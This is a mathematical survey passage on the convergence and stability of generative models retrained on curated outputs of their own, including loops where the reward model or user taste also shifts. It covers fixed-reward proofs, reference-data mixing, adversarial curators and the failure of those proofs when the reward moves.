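# Stability of curation loops in which the reward and the policy are updated on the same data

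## The loop and its two moving parts

A curation loop repeatedly trains a generative model on a selection of its own outputs. In each round, the model produces candidates, a person or a scoring program selects some of them, and developers retrain the model on the selection. Researchers also call such models self-consuming. Two quantities describe the state of the loop at round $t$. The policy, $p_t$, is the model's probability distribution over outputs, so $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the model produces the output $x$. The reward, $r_t(x)$, is the score that determines which outputs the selection favours. It may represent a person's taste, or it may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

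Most of the theory published since 2024 covers fixed-reward loops, in which the policy changes but the reward $r_t$ is the same at every round. In a coupled loop, the reward also changes in response to what the policy has produced, so the reward and the policy each depend on the other's last state.

### One round of curation

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with Midjourney, a commercial image generator that people use through the chat platform Discord. A user types a prompt, Midjourney returns four images, and the user chooses one to upscale, which means getting it in higher resolution. Only the upscaled image enters JourneyDB, a public dataset. According to *JourneyDB* (2023), a crawler downloaded the images and their prompts from the public Discord channel. The user's click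 records a comparison among the four images, and nobody in this chain writes down a reward.

These picks have served as training data. *aMUSEd* (2024) describes an open image model whose 256-pixel version was fine-tuned on JourneyDB for 80,000 steps, and whose 512-pixel version was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on a mixture that included JourneyDB. This model therefore learned from picks among another model's images. The theory studies a simpler, closed loop, in which one model trains on its own selected outputs.

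To turn the click into mathematics, Ferbach and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry rule, a standard model of choice between two options. With a parameter $\tau$ for the sharpness of choice, the probability that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\tau r(x)}}{e^{\tau r(x)} + e^{\tau r(y)}}.$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability 1/2. If they differ, a larger $\tau$ makes the person more likely to pick the option with the higher reward. Luce's rule extends this to $K$ candidates ($K = 4$ for Midjourney), where the person picks $x_k$ with probability $e^{\tau r(x_k)} / \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r(x_j)}$.

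*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives rewards for an imaginary user who likes pictures of airplanes and ships: about 0.837 for an airplane, 0.009 for a cat and 0 for a frog. At $\tau = 1$, the user prefers the airplane to the cat with probability $e^{0.837}/(e^{0.837} + e^{0.009})$, or about 70%. From a set of one airplane, one cat and two frogs, the user picks the airplane 43% of the time and each of the others about 19% of the time. With the same rewards at $\tau = 5$, the value used in the paper's main experiments, the airplane beats the cat 98% of the time and is picked from the set of four 96% of the time.

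In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add a random term to each candidate's reward, which covers both disagreement between users and the inconsistency of a single user.

### How the selection changes the policy

Suppose that the model draws $K$ candidates independently from $p_t$ and a user picks one. An output $x$ can appear in any of the $K$ places, and in each place it must beat $K-1$ random rivals. The probability that the pick is $x$ is therefore $p_t(x)$ multiplied by a curation weight,

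$$H_t(x) = K \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{e^{\tau r_t(x)} + S}\right].$$

Here $S$ is the sum of $e^{\tau r_t(y)}$ over the $K-1$ rivals $y$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over draws of those rivals from $p_t$. $H_t(x)$ is therefore $K$ times the chance that $x$ wins against rivals from the same policy. Outputs with a weight above 1 are more common among the picks than among the candidates, and outputs with a weight below 1 are rarer. The average weight under $p_t$ is exactly 1, so the picks also form a probability distribution. Every weight is less than $K$, so with four candidates, one round of selection cannot make any output four times as frequent. Ferbach and colleagues therefore treat a small $K$ as a form of regularisation.

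Developers often mix the picks with data from a fixed source, $p_{\text{ref}}$, such as photographs or samples from the original model. Let $\eta$ be the curated share, the fraction of the training data that consists of picks. The remaining $1-\eta$ is reference data. Training by maximum likelihood fits the model to this mixture, and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, given unlimited data, matches it exactly:

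$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\, p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\, p_t(x)\, H_t(x).$$

This is the policy update. The theorems mostly concern this idealised version, which leaves out the errors that finite samples and imperfect training cause in a real run.

When $K$ is very large, the sum over rivals settles near $K$ times its average, and the weight takes a simple form:

$$H_t(x) \to \frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_t}\left[e^{\tau r_t(z)}\right]}.$$

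Suppose a policy initially draws airplanes and cats equally often, with the rewards above, $\tau = 1$ and no reference data. After one round, the share of airplanes is about 60% with two candidates, 65% with four and 70% in the large-$K$ limit. If half of the training data is reference data split equally between airplanes and cats, the share with four candidates falls to 57.5%.

The limit also links curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fitting language models to human preferences. RLHF raises the expected reward while penalizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from a reference policy. The penalty is multiplied by a KL weight $\kappa$. The best policy under this objective is proportional to the reference policy times $e^{r(x)/\kappa}$. One round of large-$K$ curation without reference data therefore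 produces the best policy under the RLHF objective, with $p_t$ as the reference policy and $\kappa = 1/\tau$.

### How the reward moves

A coupled loop needs a second equation:

$$r_{t+1} = G(r_t,\ \text{data from } p_{t+1}).$$

The function $G$ represents whatever process changes the reward. The policy and the reward update on the same data in the sense that the outputs of $p_{t+1}$ are the candidates for the policy's next training data and also change the reward used to select among them. The reward may respond to everything the policy produces, not just the selected outputs. Some procedures update the reward before the policy, which only changes where we say a round starts.

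The reward may move because people's taste drifts towards what they see. Wei and colleagues describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, scaled to length 1, and a taste by a vector $w_t$ of length at most 1. The reward is their inner product, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, which is high when the output points the same way as the taste. After retraining, the taste moves part of the way towards the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the new policy's outputs:

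$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\, w_t + \beta\, \bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

The adaptation rate $\beta$ is 0.01 in their main experiments, so each round closes one hundredth of the gap. (Their version also projects the result back onto vectors of length at most 1, but a weighted average of two such vectors is never longer than that.)

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) draws on 693,528 prompts from Midjourney's Discord server and gives initial evidence that users adapt their wording to what the model handles well, but this doesn't show that their taste changes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to measuring a change in taste, with an experiment on images from Stable Diffusion, another image generator. After seeing its pictures of financial managers, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial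 manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%, while a control group that saw fractals showed no such rise. Still, this is a shift in judgement about who holds a job rather than in taste, and it was measured over a single session. Neither study examined what happens when the model is trained on the altered choices.

In iterative RLHF, the reward instead changes because developers refit the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure in three steps. First, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt and an annotator marks the better one. The developers then add this comparison to all the earlier ones and refit the reward to the whole set. Finally, they train the policy against the new reward. Here $G$ fits the reward by maximising the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry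 rule, usually with some regularisation. The estimate of people's preferences can change even if the preferences themselves stay constant.

The loop's behaviour depends heavily on whether old comparisons stay in the set. If they do, the newest comparison is one among $t$ at round $t$, and the reward tends to move less as the set grows. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a version in which the reward model fits only the current policy's outputs, so data from earlier rounds doesn't limit how much it changes. They count the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) among the real systems that retrain the reward model on new data from the current policy.

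A language model can also judge its own outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model write several answers to each prompt, grade them when prompted to act as a judge, and then train on pairs of better-graded and worse-graded answers. Here the reward $r_t$ is the grade the model gives at round $t$, so no person needs to compare answers after the start. Because the policy and reward share one set of weights, training the policy also changes the reward without a separate step.

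### Notation across the papers

The papers use different letters for the same quantities. Ferbach and colleagues weight curated data by $\lambda$ and reference data by 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ the curated share is one half. Zhao and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the reference share.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Ferbach and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated share | $\eta$ | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | $1-\alpha$ | $\eta$ |
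| Reference share | $1-\eta$ | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | $\alpha$ | $1-\eta$ |
| Choice sharpness | $\tau$ | set to 1 | set to 1 | $\tau$ |
| Adaptation rate | $\beta$ | none (fixed reward) | none (fixed reward) | $\beta$ |

The letter $\beta$ needs particular care. Ferbach and colleagues, like Gauthier and colleagues, use it for the KL weight, which is $\kappa$ here.

### Fixed points, stability and contraction

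A joint fixed point is a pair $(p^*, r^*)$ that one full round of both updates leaves unchanged. Wei and colleagues call it an equilibrium. A loop may have no such pair, one, or several. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, and globally stable if the loop reaches it from any starting point. Neither kind of stability guarantees that the fixed point is good by the standard people held before the loop began.

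A small example shows how these four questions differ. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers to one prompt. People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no single score per answer can reproduce it. Suppose that developers, using no reference data, repeatedly fit a Bradley-Terry reward $r$ to comparisons of the policy's current answers, multiply each answer's probability by $e^{\tau r}$, and rescale.

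If the policy gives all three answers equally often, the best-fitting reward is the same for each by symmetry, so the policy does not change. A policy that gives only one answer does not change either, because there is nothing to compare. These four policies are the only fixed points, and none of them is stable. If a policy that gives only the first answer starts to give the third occasionally, the third wins two out of three comparisons with the first. Its fitted reward is then higher by $\log 2$, and at $\tau = 1$ its share roughly doubles each round while it is small. Near the even mixture, a slight imbalance passes from answer to answer and grows by about 7% a round. The even mixture is also a poor summary of what people want, because its fitted reward is the same for all three answers, although people prefer one answer to the other by two to one in every pair.

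Dong and colleagues prove that at any fixed point of such a joint update, the reward is constant over the outputs the policy still produces, which accounts for the flat reward. They regard such a point as degenerate because the reward no longer ranks those outputs. But the reward would also be constant if the policy had narrowed to the one answer everybody likes best, so a constant reward alone does not show that the outcome is bad. With reference data, the reward no longer has to be constant, because low-reward outputs are put back into the training set at every round.

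Many of the proofs rely on contraction. One round of the loop, $F$, is a contraction if it brings any two states closer by at least a constant factor, meaning $d(F(a), F(b)) \le c\, d(a,b)$ with $c < 1$, where $d$ measures distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point and geometric convergence to it from every start. With $c = 0.9$, twenty rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point by at least 88%. In a coupled loop, $d$ has to measure the policy and the reward together, so a contraction in the policy alone is not enough. Zhao and colleagues also use "stability" to mean how little the policy changes when someone alters the reward by a bounded amount.

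Contraction guarantees that a fixed point exists, is unique and is globally stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is good. With $\eta = 0$, the loop reproduces the reference data in a single round, regardless of anyone's preferences. When the reward is also updated, the quality of the fixed point depends on which reward is used to measure it. Wei and colleagues show that, without reference data, a policy that draws only cats and a taste that exactly matches the features of cats form a joint fixed point. Under that final taste, a cat gets the maximum reward of 1, whereas the airplane enthusiast in the earlier example would have given it 0.009.

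## What is proved when the reward stays fixed

Ferbach and colleagues prove results for a loop that trains only on curated outputs and for one that also mixes in reference data. With the choice sharpness $\tau$ set to 1, they track the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rather than the average reward. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward among the outputs the initial policy can produce.

### Training on curated outputs alone

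Without reference data ($\eta = 1$), the average of $e^{r(x)}$ never falls from one round to the next. Let $m_t$ be this average under the policy $p_t$, and let $v_t$ be the variance of $e^{r(x)}$ under the same policy. Lemma 2.2 of the paper gives a minimum for the rise:

$$m_{t+1} - m_t \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) v_t\, e^{-r_*}.$$

The variance measures how much the policy's outputs differ in $e^{r(x)}$. If they all tie, selection cannot improve anything.

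The proof compares the winning candidate with a randomly chosen one. Write $u_i = e^{r(x_i)}$ for the $K$ candidates. A random candidate has an expected value of $\sum u_i / K$. The winner has an expected value of $\sum u_i^2 / \sum u_i$, because each candidate wins with probability proportional to $u_i$. The difference between the two is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(u_i-u_j)^2}{K\sum_i u_i},$$

which is never negative. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each squared difference averages twice the variance, and the denominator is at most $K^2 e^{r_*}$. Putting these together gives the lemma. (The paper's appendix prints some of the inequality signs in this proof the wrong way round, but the argument holds.)

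The average of $e^{r(x)}$ starts at 1.66 for the policy that draws airplanes (reward 0.837) and cats (reward 0.009) equally often. With four candidates, the lemma guarantees an average of at least 1.80 after one round, and the exact value is 1.85.

Since the average can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance with them. The variance could also reach zero if the policy settled on mediocre outputs with equal rewards. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that the share of outputs within any given distance of $r_*$ never falls. In any set of candidates, the near-best ones have above-average values of $e^{r(x)}$, so they are selected at least in proportion to their share of the set. As long as the average is clearly below $e^{r_*}$, these near-best outputs keep the variance above some positive number, and the average rises by at least a fixed amount each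 round. That can't continue forever, so the average must converge to $e^{r_*}$.

Theorem 2.1 describes the policy itself. It assumes that the initial policy gives the best-scoring outputs, those with $r(x) = r_*$, a positive total probability. The policy then converges to $p_*$, which is the initial policy restricted to those outputs and rescaled:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, p_t) \to 0.$$

The curation weight of an output depends only on its reward, so the probabilities of all the best-scoring outputs grow by the same factor in each round and keep their original proportions. The KL divergence therefore equals minus the logarithm of their total share, and the proof only has to show that this share approaches 1. It does because the best outputs have the largest weight, so the probabilities of near-best outputs can't grow faster.

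The loop can't produce an output to which the initial policy gives zero probability, however much people would like it. Among the outputs it can produce, those tied for the highest reward survive in their original proportions, and any that score even slightly lower eventually disappear.

A policy is a fixed point exactly when all its outputs have the same reward, so there are many fixed points. A policy that draws only cats is one, but it is not stable. If it starts to draw an airplane once in a million outputs, the airplanes' share grows at first by about 73% a round with four candidates. This assumes the idealised update with unlimited data. In a real run with a few thousand samples a round, an airplane this rare would probably never appear among the candidates.

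The large-$K$ limit extends the link to RLHF from one round to many. Each round multiplies the policy by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales it, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

This is the best policy under the RLHF objective when the initial model is the reference policy and the KL weight is $\kappa = 1/t$, so ten rounds of curation correspond to $\kappa = 0.1$. Each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the initial model, although the loop neither computes a penalty nor fits a reward. In the airplane example, the odds of an airplane rise by a factor of 2.29 each round, and airplanes make up 98% of the outputs after five rounds.

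### Adding reference data

Theorem 2.2 shows that a model trained on a mixture of real data and its own uncurated samples returns exponentially fast to the best fit to the real data, provided that it starts near this fit and that the fit is close enough to the data. If the samples are curated, the best fit is no longer a fixed point. The first selection shifts the policy away from it unless everything in the real data has the same reward.

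Ferbach and colleagues therefore ask how much the reward improves and how far the policy can drift. For both questions they start the loop at the reference distribution, $p_0 = p_{\text{ref}}$. The starting average $m_0$ and variance $v_0$ are therefore those of the reference data. Theorem 2.3 gives a minimum improvement that holds at every later round:

$$m_t - m_0 \ge \eta(1-\eta)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) v_0\, e^{-r_*}.$$

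The paper writes the factor $\eta(1-\eta)^2$ as $\lambda/(1+\lambda)^3$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of curated data relative to reference data. The reasoning follows Lemma 2.2 but adds that the reference data restores some variance at every round, so selection always has differences to act on. The bound is a poor guide to choosing $\eta$ because it goes to zero as $\eta$ approaches 1, even though a loop with no reference data reaches the highest average.

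Theorem 2.4 limits the drift. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then at every round

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr).$$

The condition holds exactly when the curated share of the training data is below $1/K$. With two candidates and $\lambda = 0.5$, one third of the training data is curated. The bound is then $-\log(1 - 0.5) = \log 2$, or about 0.69.

With a fixed reward, suppose that no output is currently more than twice as frequent as in the reference data. Selection between two candidates can at most double an output's frequency, to four times the reference level. The new policy is two thirds reference data and one third selected outputs, so the output's frequency is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 = 2$ times the reference level. The limit of two therefore holds at every round, and the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm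 of this ratio, cannot exceed $\log 2$.

In many cases the policy stays far inside this limit. When airplanes and cats are equally common in the reference data, the same settings lead to a policy that draws airplanes about 55% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference data is about 0.005. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises by 0.063, more than the 0.014 that Theorem 2.3 guarantees. But a rare output with a very high reward nearly doubles in frequency.

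The bound also does not apply when the curated share is too large. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, it requires more than three quarters of the training data to come from the reference source. Even where it applies, it only confines the policy to a region around $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy could in principle move within that region without ever settling.

### The image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues illustrate these results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 samples, and the researchers simulated choices among sets of these samples to select 2,500 for retraining. The reward came from a separate image classifier, which was 92.39% accurate on test pictures and did not change during the run.

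In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane. Over ten rounds without real data, the average reward rose steadily and the generator collapsed to airplanes, as Theorem 2.1 predicts.

A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it predicted. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others and the loop amplified that difference. With real data mixed in at $\lambda = 1/2$, the classes stayed roughly equal in number while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

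The main figures each show a single run, but three independent runs in the appendix varied little. The mixed run suggests that reference data can stabilise a loop where the proof does not apply, since at $\lambda = 1/2$ Theorem 2.4 covers only comparisons between two candidates. However, the curve only looks stable over a short run, which is weaker evidence than a proof of convergence.

A simpler experiment shows why Theorem 2.1 requires the best outputs to have positive probability. The researchers trained a diffusion model on points from eight clusters and rewarded closeness to the centre of one cluster. They gave all points within a distance of 1 from that centre the same top reward. The theory then predicts that the policy will end up producing only points in this disc, in their original proportions. If the reward peaked at a single point, the policy would keep narrowing forever.

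### When the mixed loop converges

Zhao and colleagues prove the missing convergence results. They divide the problem into four regimes, according to whether the number of candidates is finite or infinite and whether the training data includes a reference share. The reward and the distribution of noise in the curators' choices are the same at every round.

| Candidates | Reference share | Main condition | Long-run policy |
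|---|---|---|---|
| Finite $K$ | 0 | Best outputs have positive initial probability | Initial policy restricted to the best outputs |
| Infinite $K$ | 0 | Best outputs have positive initial probability | Initial policy restricted to the best outputs |
| Finite $K$ | Positive | Reference share above $1 - 1/K$ | A unique fixed point, with no known formula |
| Infinite $K$ | Positive | Met automatically if the best outputs have positive reference probability | A unique fixed point, with an explicit formula |

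With noisy curators, "best" means the highest value of $e^{r(x)}$ after averaging over the noise.

For finite $K$ with reference data, the proof is a contraction argument. The distance between two policies is their total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If two policies are at distance $d$, we can pair up their draws so that any one candidate differs with probability $d$. A set of $K$ candidates then differs with probability at most $Kd$, and the same bound applies to the winner. Since picks make up a share $\eta$ of the training data, one round of the loop multiplies the distance by at most $K\eta$, which is below 1 exactly when the reference share exceeds $1 - 1/K$.

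This is the same condition as in Theorem 2.4, but here it guarantees convergence to a single fixed point. With two candidates and $\eta = 1/3$, the contraction factor is $2/3$, so ten rounds remove at least 98% of the initial distance. The airplane example converges faster, with a factor of about 0.32 near its fixed point. Wei and colleagues apply the same fixed-point theorem to a loop in which taste also changes.

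The threshold looks stricter than it needs to be. It rises with the number of candidates, from 75% reference data at $K = 4$ to 95% at $K = 20$, because it is derived for the worst case, in which changing one candidate always changes the winner. With only two possible outputs, we can check directly that any positive share of reference data is enough, provided that the reference data contains both outputs. The share of airplanes among the picks is an increasing, concave function of their share among the candidates, so the loop has one fixed point and moves steadily towards it. For more than two outputs, Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens at or below the threshold.

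With infinitely many candidates, they avoid the threshold by changing how they measure distance. The update is then a linear map followed by a rescaling. The Hilbert projective metric, which ignores rescaling, compares two policies by the largest and smallest values of their ratio. A positive linear map never increases this distance, and Zhao and colleagues show that in this loop it shrinks to zero. Without noise, the limit is

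$$p_*(x) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-\eta\, e^{r(x)}/c},$$

where $c$ is the average of $e^{r(x)}$ under $p_*$ itself. The formula is the sum of a geometric series. Every round adds fresh reference data in the amount $(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and each later round multiplies what remains of it by $\eta e^{r(x)}/c$. High-reward outputs fade slowly, so more of them accumulate.

If half of the training data is reference data, split equally between airplanes and cats, the limit is 66% airplanes. The proof also requires the averages of $e^{r(x)}$ to stay above a positive constant and the initial policy to be at most a constant multiple of the reference distribution. If the loop starts at the reference distribution, the average of $e^{r(x)}$ ends up higher than it started by at least $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x)}]/e^{r_*}$. This bound increases with the curated share,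 unlike the bound in Theorem 2.3.

### Adversarial curators

In practice, curators don't all choose according to one honest preference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that recruits people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's platform. At round $t$, a share $\phi_t$ of the curators are malicious and choose according to their own reward, $\tilde r_t$. Both $\phi_t$ and $\tilde r_t$ may change from round to round. The genuine users' reward $r$ is fixed and is the paper's measure of success.

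Without reference data and in the large-$K$ limit, their update implies that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ changes in one round by exactly

$$(1-\phi_t)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]} + \phi_t\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}\left[e^{r},e^{\tilde r_t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{\tilde r_t}\right]}.$$

Genuine users contribute the variance term, as in Lemma 2.2. Malicious users contribute a covariance, which is positive if they tend to like the same outputs as genuine users and negative if they tend to like the opposite. Wei and Zhang give corresponding bounds for finite $K$. They conclude that the loop still reaches the users' favourites when the covariance is positive, but that this is no longer guaranteed when it is negative.

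The loop can still succeed when the covariance is negative. If malicious users swap the rewards for airplanes and cats but make up less than about 30% of the curators, the policy still converges to airplanes alone, because the variance term outweighs the covariance. At 40%, it settles at about 76% airplanes.

Reference data offers limited protection. For a constant malicious share, Wei and Zhang prove a lower bound on the average of $e^{r(x)}$ that again depends on the covariance. When the covariance is negative, the bound is below the average in the real data, so it no longer rules out a policy that users like less than the data it started from, but it doesn't prove that the loop must fail. Because the malicious reward may change arbitrarily, the results mostly control the average reward and don't identify a limit for the policy.

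### Two fixed rewards

If the malicious share and the malicious reward are also constant, the malicious users are mathematically equivalent to a second group with different taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies this update as a model of legitimate disagreement. Each selection uses the reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. The reward therefore varies between selections, but $r_1$, $r_2$ and $q$ stay fixed and do not depend on what the policy has produced.

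The analysis takes the large-$K$ limit and assumes no reference data. It considers two separate groups of outputs, one containing everything close to the best under $r_1$ and the other everything close to the best under $r_2$. The main assumption is that every output outside these groups always has a combined curation weight below a constant less than 1. The probability of these outside outputs then shrinks to zero geometrically. The assumption covers the whole path of the policy, so checking it requires following the loop as well as knowing the two rewards.

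The remaining question is how the policy divides itself between the groups. If the reward $r_1$ scores the second group's outputs almost as highly as its own favourites, selections under $r_1$ also help the second group. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage. Let $\ell_1$ bound how strongly $r_1$ favours the second group's outputs relative to the first group's, and define $\ell_2$ in the same way for $r_2$. Both shrink exponentially as the gap in reward between the groups grows. If the first group's share settles at $a$, then

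$$\frac{q-\ell_1}{1-\ell_1} \le a \le \frac{q}{1-\ell_2},$$

with the bounds cut off at 0 and 1. For $q = 0.5$ and a leakage of 0.06 each way, $a$ lies between 47% and 53%. At a leakage of 0.45, the range widens to between 9% and 91%. When $q$ lies between $\ell_1$ and $1-\ell_2$, neither group can vanish, even if the share never settles. In the example with swapped rewards, a direct calculation shows that airplanes and cats coexist whenever $q$ is between about 30% and 70%.

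Every limit that the policy approaches along some sequence of rounds is thus a mixture of the two groups. This is slightly weaker than convergence, since the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that keeps moving among several such mixtures. When leakage vanishes and each reward is constant within each group, the first group's share $a$ approaches $q$. Falahati and colleagues identify this mixture with a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise from game theory that maximises a weighted product of both sides' gains over no agreement. Here the product is proportional to $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a = q$.

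The CIFAR-10 experiments support the claim about diversity but fit the predicted shares less well. Diversity was measured by the entropy of the generated classes, which is 0 for a single class and about 2.30 for ten equally common ones. The entropy was 0.032 with a single reward, 1.098 with two equally likely rewards, and 1.687 with five. But with two rewards and $q = 0.3$, it was only 0.036. A mixture of two classes at 30% and 70% would have an entropy of 0.61, so the generator had almost completely lost the minority's class. At $q = 0.4$ the entropy was 0.791. The theorem's conditions may have failed in these runs, which used finite samples and a finite number of candidates, but in either case a group with 30% of the selections can't rely on keeping 30% of the outputs.

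The groups also have to be far enough apart. In an experiment with two clusters of points, the policy kept both when their centres were well separated, but collapsed to a compromise region between them when the distance fell below about 2.

### Several interacting models

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's outputs, such as one that writes captions for images and one that draws images from captions. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data, and the synthetic data may come from either model. The two policies change together, while the reward functions of each model's users, the distributions of real data and the mixing weights stay fixed.

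The paper calls a pair of models stable if each is already the best fit to the data that the pair produces, which makes the pair a fixed point of the joint update. If both models use a large enough share of real data, there is exactly one such pair, and the loop converges to it whether the models update simultaneously or in turn. As in the contraction proof of Zhao and colleagues, real data limits how much a change in the models alters their next training set. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in each model's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards around a single minimum. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, although the paper reports the same behaviour in experiments without it.

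When two models train on each other's outputs, convergence no longer implies that more curation is better. Increasing the first model's curated share changes its outputs and therefore the second model's training data, and the second model's outputs then feed back into the first model's training. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which this indirect effect outweighs the direct benefit and leaves the first model with a lower average reward from its own users.

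This is the closest of the three extensions to a coupled loop, because two learned systems change in response to each other. The framework allows one of them to be a classifier that labels the other's outputs. But the users' reward functions, not the classifier, still determine which data is selected for training, and neither model's outputs can change those functions.

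## Which steps of the proofs fail when the reward moves

Convergence proofs for a fixed reward argue either that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises until only the best-scoring outputs remain, or that reference data makes each round a contraction. Both arguments require $r$ to be the same in every round. If the reward moves, the average can fall, the set of best-scoring outputs can change, and a contraction in the policy is no longer enough to prove that both the policy and the reward converge. Derivations and numerical examples below that have no named source are original and have not been peer reviewed. The choice sharpness $\tau$ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

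### The average can fall

Lemma 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues compares the old and new policies under the same reward, $r_t$. In a coupled loop, however, the next selection uses $r_{t+1}$, so the change in the average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r_{t+1}}]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_t}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r_t}]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_t}]}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r_{t+1}}-e^{r_t}]}_{\text{change of reward}}.$$

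By the lemma, the selection part is never negative when there is no reference data. The other part can be positive or negative, and when it is negative, it can outweigh the gain from selection. In the airplane and cat example, one round with four candidates raises the average from 1.66 to 1.85. If the user's rewards for airplanes and cats then swap, the average drops to 1.46, below where it started.

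A rising average also tells us less than it did. It may rise because taste has moved towards what the policy already produces, while the outputs have become worse by the original reward $r_0$. In the large-$K$ limit without reference data, one round changes the average of $e^{r_0}$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r_0}, e^{r_t}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_t}]}.$$

This is Wei and Zhang's formula for malicious curators when every curator is malicious. It is negative whenever the current reward tends to be high for outputs whose original reward is low.

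Part of the argument still holds if the changes in the reward shrink quickly enough. Write $m_t$ for the average of $e^{r_t}$ under $p_t$, and suppose that no output's reward changes by more than $\delta_t$ between rounds $t$ and $t+1$. Then $m_{t+1} \ge e^{-\delta_t} m_t$, so the product $m_t\, e^{\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_{t-1}}$ never falls. If the $\delta_t$ have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded, this product converges, and therefore $m_t$ does too. The argument doesn't show whether the limit of $m_t$ is the highest possible value, or which outputs the policy ends up producing.

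### The best outputs are no longer one set

The proof of Theorem 2.1 relies on two facts: selection never reduces the total share of outputs close to the top reward, and tied outputs keep their initial proportions. When the reward moves, both facts hold only within a round. An output that scores near the top at round 50 may have scored badly for the previous 49 rounds, in which case selection will have made it rare, so its initial share no longer gives a lower bound on its current share. Two outputs keep their initial proportions only if they tie in every round, because a single round in which one scores higher changes their ratio and later ties preserve that change.

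The description of fixed points also changes. In a coupled loop, a policy whose outputs all have the same reward stays unchanged for one round, but the reward may then change so that those outputs no longer tie.

### The policy accumulates past rewards

In the large-$K$ limit without reference data, we can say exactly what replaces the fixed target. Each round multiplies $p_t(x)$ by $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$ and divides by a number that is the same for every output. After $T$ rounds, the product of these factors gives

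$$p_T(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\tau \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x)\right).$$

With a constant reward, this is the result of Ferbach and colleagues that $t$ rounds of curation multiply the policy by $e^{t\,r(x)}$. The derivation places no condition on how the rewards arise, so the identity also holds when each $r_t$ depends on earlier policies. For two outputs $x$ and $y$, it becomes

$$\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(y)} = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)} + \tau\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(r_t(x)-r_t(y)\bigr).$$

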